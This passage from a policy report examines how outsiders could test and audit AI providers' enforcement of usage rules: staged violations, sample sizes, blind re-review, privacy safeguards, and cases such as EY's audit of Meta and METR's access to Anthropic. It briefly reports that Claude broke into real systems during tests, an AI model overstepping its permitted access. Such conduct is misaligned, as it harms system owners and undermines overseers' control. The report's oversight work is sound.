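|---|---|---|
| A nonsense phrase that the provider has set its classifier to flag | Review, sanctions, notices and appeals | Doesn't test detection, and reviewers need instructions to treat it as a violation |
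| A phishing email from an invented bank, sent only to the tester | Detection and everything after it | A reviewer may notice that the bank doesn't exist |
| Two testers sharing one login where the terms forbid it | Enforcement of contractual rules | Shows little about dangerous misuse |
| A lesson on how to recognise phishing | Wrongful flags and bans | Not a violation, so it can't measure recall |

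Antivirus companies have used something like the nonsense phrase for decades. Their programs are all set to detect a particular harmless file as a virus. A similar test would work for hash-matching. The provider could add the hash of an ordinary landscape photo to its list, and someone could then upload the photo to see what happens. This is the only acceptable way for outsiders to test enforcement against child sexual abuse material, because possessing such material is a crime.

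The invented bank is the best choice for comparing languages, with the phishing lesson as a control. The university sets up pairs of accounts that match in everything except language, including plan, country, age, model, number of messages and history of ordinary chats. A coin toss decides which account in each pair uses Portuguese. Native speakers check that the two versions are equally suspicious, since a clumsy translation could look more or less like fraud. The university runs both accounts on the same day so that a classifier update affects them equally.

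The same design can compare free and paid plans or two countries. Comparing the app with the API is harder because the provider expects different traffic from each, and a pair can never match completely.

Before the first message, the researchers should write down what they will count and leave a dated copy with the trustee. Otherwise they could later choose whichever way of counting gives the most dramatic result. "Banned or suspended within 30 days" is a good main outcome. They should record refusals, warnings and slower service separately, with the number of days until each. They should also decide in advance how to treat accounts that the provider closes for another reason, such as a suspicious registration.

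Recording refusals also helps explain differences in ban rates between languages. If the model writes a phishing email in Portuguese but refuses in English, the Portuguese account has a finished phishing email in its history, while the English account has only a request. A higher ban rate in Portuguese might then be consistent enforcement. To separate the effect of refusals from that of uneven enforcement, the researchers could have testers paste in a phishing email they wrote themselves and ask the model to correct its spelling, so that both accounts contain the same offence even if the model refuses.

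### How many accounts a test needs

A small test can easily miss infrequent enforcement. If a provider bans a share p of accounts like the test accounts, the chance of seeing no bans in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 trials and p at 10%, that chance is about 4%. So a researcher who sees no bans in 30 trials can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 10%, but can't conclude that the provider never bans such accounts. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no bans, the upper limit on the true rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 trials.

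Comparing two groups takes more accounts. A common formula for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true sanction rates in the two groups. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them and a 5% risk of a false alarm if they are equal.

| True sanction rates | Accounts per group |
|---|---|
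| 80% and 40% | About 20 |
| 80% and 60% | About 80 |
| 80% and 70% | About 290 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |

An outside test with 160 accounts, 80 in each group, could detect that a provider bans 80% of English-speaking phishers and only 60% of Portuguese-speaking ones, but it wouldn't measure the gap precisely. If the provider banned 64 accounts in one group and 48 in the other, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 percentage points. If a provider sanctions very few violators in either group, a university probably can't afford a test large enough to detect a difference, and only the provider's own records would show whether one exists.

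The formula also assumes that each account is a separate trial. If all 80 accounts in a group share a payment card, the provider may catch one and ban the other 79 with it, which is one detection rather than 80. Separate cards, devices and networks reduce this problem but cost more. Partial links also reduce the information gained. If the accounts come in clusters of four, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5, 80 accounts provide only as much information as 32 independent ones.

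Researchers should pick one main comparison. If they test language, country, plan, access route and account age separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have about a 23% chance of finding at least one apparent inconsistency at a provider that treats everyone the same.

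## How independent auditors could verify enforcement

An auditor with access to a provider's records can examine decisions about real users without staging violations, such as phishing scams, to test whether the provider bans the account. The aim is to find out how often the provider wrongly decided cases under a particular rule, and whether it made more mistakes about some users than others.

### Fixing the rule and checking the logs

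The auditor starts by choosing one rule, such as the ban on phishing, and one period, such as January to March. Reviewers have to apply the policy in force on the day of the conduct, so the auditor needs that version and its internal guidance. Before anyone reviews any cases, the auditor and the provider agree in writing on what counts as an error and which groups they will compare. They also need a rule for counting group bans, because a single decision to ban a spam network could account for 400 of 1,000 sampled bans and distort the results.

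Next, the auditor has to confirm that the logs are complete, because a random sample from an incomplete list can't reveal what the list leaves out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed relevant records, though the incidents involved Claude breaking into real systems during tests, not users breaking rules. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The prospect of outside scrutiny therefore helped expose the gap before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first scan. It found nothing else as serious.

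Even with complete logs, an auditor can miss traffic that no classifier examined. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. An auditor who looked only at flags would have missed this, because those chats produced none.

The auditor can compare the list of bans with the login, billing and support systems, and ask about any account that can't log in but isn't on the list. The auditor can also compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifiers scored, which would expose a gap like the one with the contractors. Another test is to run 300 staged violations through the system and then look for them in the logs. If all 300 appear, probably no more than 1% of similar cases are missing.

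### Drawing the samples

The auditor draws three random samples, and does the drawing itself so that the provider can't choose the files.

| Sample | What counts as an error |
|---|---|
| Sanctioned accounts | The user broke no rule, or got a heavier sanction than others did for the same conduct |
| Accounts flagged but cleared | The user did break the rule |
| Accounts never flagged | The user broke the rule and nobody noticed |

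If 50 of 1,000 sampled bans turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points either way. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of bans. For Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, a 5% result would mean roughly 410,000 to 730,000 wrongful bans. That is still a wide range, but the public totals are compatible with anything from under 42,000 to around 2 million.

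Auditors could also check cleared accounts with a sample of manageable size. In the earlier example with 100 million accounts, human reviewers clear 483,525 flagged accounts, including 9,000 that broke the rule. A random sample of 1,000 cleared accounts would contain about 19 of these violators.

Unflagged accounts are much harder to audit. If 0.1% of them break the rule, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten violators, and reviewers would have to read the chats of about 9,990 innocent people to find them. Ten cases are too few to compare groups, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. A good classifier makes this harder. If it flags 90% of the violators in this example, only about one in 10,000 of the remaining accounts breaks the rule, so the auditor should expect to find one in a sample of the same size.

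The auditor therefore has to sample high-risk accounts at a higher rate. Suppose a screening program sorts 100 million unflagged accounts into a high-risk group of 1 million, with 80,000 violators, and a low-risk group of 99 million, with 20,000. The auditor draws 5,000 accounts from each group and should find about 400 violators in the first and one in the second. Scaling each result up to the size of its group gives 80,000 and 19,800, for a total of 99,800, close to the true total of 100,000.

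Those 400 cases are plenty for studying what the provider misses. The estated total of violating accounts is less reliable, because each violator in the low-risk sample stands for 19,800 accounts. The auditor could easily find none or three in that sample by chance, and the estimate would then be 80,000 or 139,400. To estimate the total most precisely, the auditor should draw about 1,600 of the 10,000 accounts from the high-risk group, or 16 times its share of all accounts. Drawing more from that group would find more violations to study but make the estimate less precise.

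The auditor also shouldn't screen with the provider's own classifier. Violations that the classifier misses would end up in the low-risk group, where the sample is least likely to include them.

### Deciding each case again

Trained reviewers then decide every sampled case again without seeing the first outcome. The auditor mixes the samples in one queue and removes the flags, sanctions, appeals and earlier notes, because a reviewer who knows the provider banned someone may look for a reason. Even then, a history that stops in the middle of a task suggests a ban, so the auditor should cut other histories short as well.

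For each case, two reviewers separately judge whether the user broke the rule, and a third settles disagreements. If they think the user did, they also choose a sanction, which the auditor compares with the one the developer imposed. Reviewers should be allowed to answer "unclear". Reporting that, for example, 3% of bans were plainly wrong and another 4% were debatable is more useful than forcing every case into right or wrong.

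The provider should then see the disagreements and be able to add evidence that the reviewers lacked. For instance, a ban based on a shared payment card may look baseless to someone who has read only the chats. The auditor should publish how many decisions changed at this stage, so readers can see how much the provider influenced the result.

Reviewers' mistakes can distort the result more than chance does. If 50 of 1,000 bans were wrong, reviewers might recognise 45 of them but also wrongly clear 19 (2%) of the 950 real violators. The audit would then report an error rate of 6.4% instead of 5%. The auditor can estimate and correct for these mistakes by adding cases with known answers, such as the staged violations from the log check.

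### Comparing languages, access routes and customers

An auditor can learn little about small groups from a random sample of 1,000 bans. If the sample includes 50 Portuguese-speaking users and three of their bans were wrong, the error rate in the sample is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The auditor should therefore sample a set number of bans from each group. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one takes about 430 bans per group, so comparing four languages takes around 1,720.

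The auditor should compare how the developer treated different types of customer who did similar things, separating first offences from repeat ones. The customer types should include free users, paying individuals, businesses, and members of vetted programmes with looser safeguards. The auditor also needs the number of accounts in each group to work out an innocent user's chance of being banned.

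An auditor can't examine the conversations of API customers with zero data retention, because those conversations no longer exist. The auditor should publish the share of traffic it couldn't examine. For the next audit period, some of these customers might agree to keep a random sample of conversations in their own storage, where the auditor could read it. Customers who volunteer may behave better than others, but their samples would still be better than no evidence.

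### Keeping the chats private

This kind of audit requires strangers to read private conversations, and most people in the unflagged sample have done nothing to warrant review. The auditor can work on the provider's own machines, where software removes names, addresses and account numbers before anyone reads a chat and nobody can copy anything out. Reviewers can start with a summary and open the full conversation only when they need it, provided the auditor checks some cases using both and compares the results.

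Auditing organisations should also limit access among their own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restrictive, only researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a code name for it. METR designed these rules for company secrets, but auditors should treat users' chats with at least as much care.

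Published results can identify people as well. A table showing one wrongly banned business customer in Malta would help competitors identify that customer, so the auditor should combine groups with fewer than, say, 50 accounts.

Auditors should agree in advance that if a reviewer finds an unflagged user who seems about to hurt someone, the reviewer will send the file straight to the provider's safety staff, even though this spoils the blind test for that account.

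### EY's examination of Meta

Meta has already had an accounting firm check its moderation figures. Sarang (2020) announced the plan in August 2020 in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*. Meta chose EY in May 2021 and published the firm's opinion, which covered three months of figures, in May 2022, 21 months after the announcement.

Sarang reports in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY recalculated Meta's enforcement figures, inspected records and questioned staff. EY also examined how Meta prevents counting errors. Meta (2022) said it computes each metric at least twice, using separate code, and investigates differences above 0.1%. EY concluded that the figures were fairly stated.

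In its letter in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), EY gave no opinion on Meta's decisions about what broke the rules. If Meta had wrongly removed a million posts but counted them correctly, EY would have approved the count.

A provider that publishes only successful appeals could leave out nearly all the decisions it reverses. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook acted on 1.2 billion pieces of spam, received 21,600 appeals and restored 54.1 million pieces. For child sexual exploitation, it received about 800 appeals and restored 180,500 pieces. Some of these restorations may not have been corrections of mistakes.

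When it released the EY result, Meta promised to report how accurate its enforcement decisions were. Three years later, in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, Meta said it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% and planned to publish global figures in its next report. A 75% cut could mean that the error rate fell from 20% to 5% or from 4% to 1%, so readers need the rate itself.

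### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act go further than EY did, because they judge whether a company complied with the law, including the duty to enforce its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an audit every year, give the auditor access to data and premises, and publish the report. Auditors can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and no firm may audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. The first reports came out in late 2024.

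Each audit covers many duties at once, and the law sets no acceptable error rate for bans. An auditor can confirm that a platform has sensible procedures and that staff follow them without measuring how many people it wrongly banned. A separate rule comes closer to measuring this by requiring the largest services to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, broken down by EU language.

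The law applies only partly to chatbots. It defines a platform as a service that stores what users provide and spreads it to the public, which a private chat doesn't do. Grok's replies on X are the clearest case for an audit, since X is already classed as a very large platform. ChatGPT's search function is another candidate, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for it in 2025, far above the threshold. But an audit of search wouldn't necessarily cover a ban for something a user typed in a private conversation.

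### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's reviews concern the dangers of AI models, not users' accounts, but they are a good test of whether an outsider can examine an AI company's internal information and publish what it finds. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal report to examine the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but did neither.

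Anthropic was already giving METR much better access by then. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) said that six METR staff received company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

A developer can still redact an auditor's report, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omitted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic thought it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The shallower October review had no redactions, probably in part because METR had seen fewer secrets.

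Auditors who can read the private version of a document can see how a true public statement misleads. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Similarly, a provider could announce that fewer than 5% of its bans were wrong when its best estimate was 4.9%.

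An enforcement audit should be easier to publish than a review of research progress, because its results are error rates, from which a competitor could learn very little about how to build a model. The conversations and the details of detection are sensitive, so the contract could let the provider redact those, but not the error rates.

One auditor could also examine several providers on the same terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part over the same four weeks in METR's assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

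### What other laws require

The EU's AI Act regulates models more than user accounts. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by evaluating models itself. Companies can sign the Act's code of practice to help show that they comply, though Meta refused. In many cases the code calls for independent evaluators, who examine models and their safeguards. Neither the Act nor the code requires a provider to let anyone re-examine a random sample of its bans.

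California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must disclose any general restrictions on what a model may be used for and how they use outside assessors, but not how they enforce the restrictions. The law focuses on catastrophes, defined partly by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed or injured 35 people, fell below the casualty threshold. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a developer follows its own framework, so if a company put an enforcement target in its framework, falsely claiming to have met it could break the law.

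New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Neither law requires audits of user sanctions.

Canada had no general AI law at the time of the Tumbler Ridge attack, because its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had lapsed in January 2025. The federal government pressed OpenAI for changes, but none of the company's promises gives an outsider access to the files. British Columbia's lawsuit could have more effect, because a court could order OpenAI to change how it handles violent conversations and to prove that it has done so.

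### OpenAI's Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with the first edition covering July to December 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but listed no metrics. OpenAI will also decide for itself which findings are "meaningful".

The first edition can't reveal much about OpenAI's newest safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that they were due to start rolling out in the weeks after October 30, so the report will cover at most two months of them. It could still provide a baseline. Even if it gives only a six-month total for police referrals, readers could subtract the more than 200 that OpenAI has already disclosed for the third quarter to get a rough figure for the fourth.

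A regular report is much better than occasional announcements, but it isn't an audit if OpenAI selects the examples and nobody checks the numbers. The most valuable addition would be an outside test of cases just below the threshold for referral to the police. Reviewers who didn't know OpenAI's decisions could read 200 accounts that it had banned for violence but not reported, mixed with some that it had reported, and decide which they would refer. The Tumbler Ridge account would have been eligible for this sample in 2025.

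OpenAI should also commit now to keeping the same definitions in every edition. Otherwise it could replace an embarrassing figure with one that can't be compared with earlier figures.

### Objections to audits

If two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every account, an audit of 1,000 bans, 1,000 cleared accounts and 10,000 unflagged accounts takes 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work, not counting the engineers' time. A company with 100 million accounts can afford this, but a start-up may not, so any legal duty to be audited should apply only above a certain size. Smaller companies could have only their bans audited, which is far cheaper and still reveals wrongful bans.

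Privacy is a better objection, especially for unflagged accounts. Even a perfectly secure audit exposes some innocent people's chats to a stranger. If auditors sample 10,000 of 100 million users, each user has a one in 10,000 chance of selection, and the provider should disclose this in its privacy policy. Some people will reasonably think that no statistic justifies exposing their chats. A provider could let users opt out, but violators would opt out too, so auditors could no longer estimate how much misuse the provider misses.

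Detailed results could also help abusers. If an audit shows that a provider misses most phishing in Portuguese, scammers will write in Portuguese. The auditor could give that result to the provider and a regulator immediately and publish it after 90 days, whether or not the provider has fixed the problem. Without a deadline, the worst results would stay secret longest. Figures on wrongful bans are much less useful to scammers and don't need a delay.

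Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a conflict of interest. Accountants work under the same arrangement, but rules limit the harm. A regulator could choose an AI developer's auditor, set the fee in advance and require a change of firm every few years.

An auditor can depend on a company for more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't check Anthropic because it is too small, has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed the social ties and has published unwelcome conclusions. For example, its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion. That is good evidence of METR's honesty, but Gyges is right about authority. A company can dismiss an evaluator like METR,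 whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, so the evaluator offers much less protection if it finds something really damaging.

Another objection is that auditing has come too early. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about talk of auditing when companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could verify. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where even the methods of measurement are unsettled. Enforcement is easier to audit because reviewers can compare a user's conduct with a written rule and measure how often they agree with each other. But her point still applies to what providers publish. An auditor could review 1,000 files to test the claim that "fewer than 2% of our bans are wrong", but couldn't verify that a company "takes misuse seriously".

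### The minimum to publish

Providers can publish claims that others could check without waiting for a law or an auditor. Enforcement figures published every six months with unchanged definitions would be enough to start with. Once there is an audit, the auditor should also disclose who paid for it and what the provider withheld.

| Figure | Broken down by | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in use and accounts sanctioned | Rule, sanction and access route | Whether bans rose faster than use |
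| Share of sanctions that were wrong, from a blind random sample, with its margin of error | Access route, main languages and customer type | Whether some innocent users face more risk than others |
| Share of cleared accounts that broke a rule | Access route, main languages and customer type | Whether reviewers are more lenient with some users |
| Estimated violators among unflagged accounts, with a range | Rule and access route | How much misuse the provider misses |
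| Appeals decided, won and still waiting, with reversals made without an appeal listed separately | Rule | How many mistakes the provider corrects |
| Median days from first flag to sanction, and from appeal to decision | Rule and customer type | Whether some violations or customers get faster attention |
| Cases considered for a police referral, and cases referred | Country and type of threat | How selective the provider is |
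| Share of traffic that no classifier checked or that left no record to review | Access route | How much of the service the other figures leave out |
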